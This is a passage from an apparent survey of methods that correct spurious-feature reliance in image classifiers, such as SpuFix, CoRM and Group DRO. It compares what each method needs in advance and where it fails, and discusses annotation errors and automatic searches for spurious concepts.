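- *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reduces the inequality between the losses of different classes, which in its example lowered reliance on a feature specific to one class.

Fazla and Hashemi base their selection on the assumption that networks learn spurious features faster than core ones. A feature that is spurious for one class and core for another challenges this assumption. For example, a mountain is probably easy to learn for "volcano" too, where it is the right feature.

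### What each method has to know

The methods divide the work between people and data in different ways.

| Method | What it needs in advance | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| SpuFix | spurious components of each class | cues nobody marked; objects without their usual surroundings |
| Penalty on one logit | images with and without the attribute; the class to correct | inaccurate direction |
| Conditional correction | the same, and a reliable condition | correction runs at the wrong time |
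| CoRM | core mask for each training image | wrong or missing masks |
| MT-CRL | environments in which the correlation differs | shortcuts that are equally strong in all of them |
| Group DRO, last-layer retraining | attribute labels for the groups | very small groups; unlabelled attributes |

Annotation errors affect SpuFix and CoRM differently. If someone wrongly marks a core component of "fountain" as spurious, SpuFix weakens the evidence for fountains but does not change the other logits. In CoRM, wrongly labeling a feature "core" matters more than wrongly labeling one "spurious", because the mask combines all core features of the class. Crowd workers judged only one of the four nearly identical neurons for "groom" to be core, but that one label would be enough to protect the region from noise. For the 15 classes without a core mask, such as "space bar", the objective becomes ordinary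 ERM, so CoRM corrects nothing.

CoRM has an advantage over SpuFix for features nobody inspected, because it adds noise to everything outside the core mask, including objects nobody listed, such as a bird feeder. SpuFix can correct only the components that a person marked. Its developers inspected ten components per class and marked none in 767 classes, so SpuFix leaves the logits for those classes unchanged.

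Automatic searches could extend the lists. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares the most relevant neurons of 26 ImageNet classes with lists of valid and spurious concepts for each class. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) needs no human annotation. It counts a concept as spurious if the network relies on it for a class but the two rarely occur together in unbiased data. The keys around a space bar would count as a legitimate cue under this rule because they usually appear with it, and comparing environments gives the same result. The search therefore finds only unstable correlations, and a person still has to decide what is part of the object.

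Identifying the spurious features may not be enough to correct for them. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods that ask a language model which attributes are likely to be spurious. On images of cars with two shortcuts at once, the background and a nearby object, these methods did worse than a plain linear classifier with no correction. Giving them accurate descriptions of both shortcuts did not close the gap.
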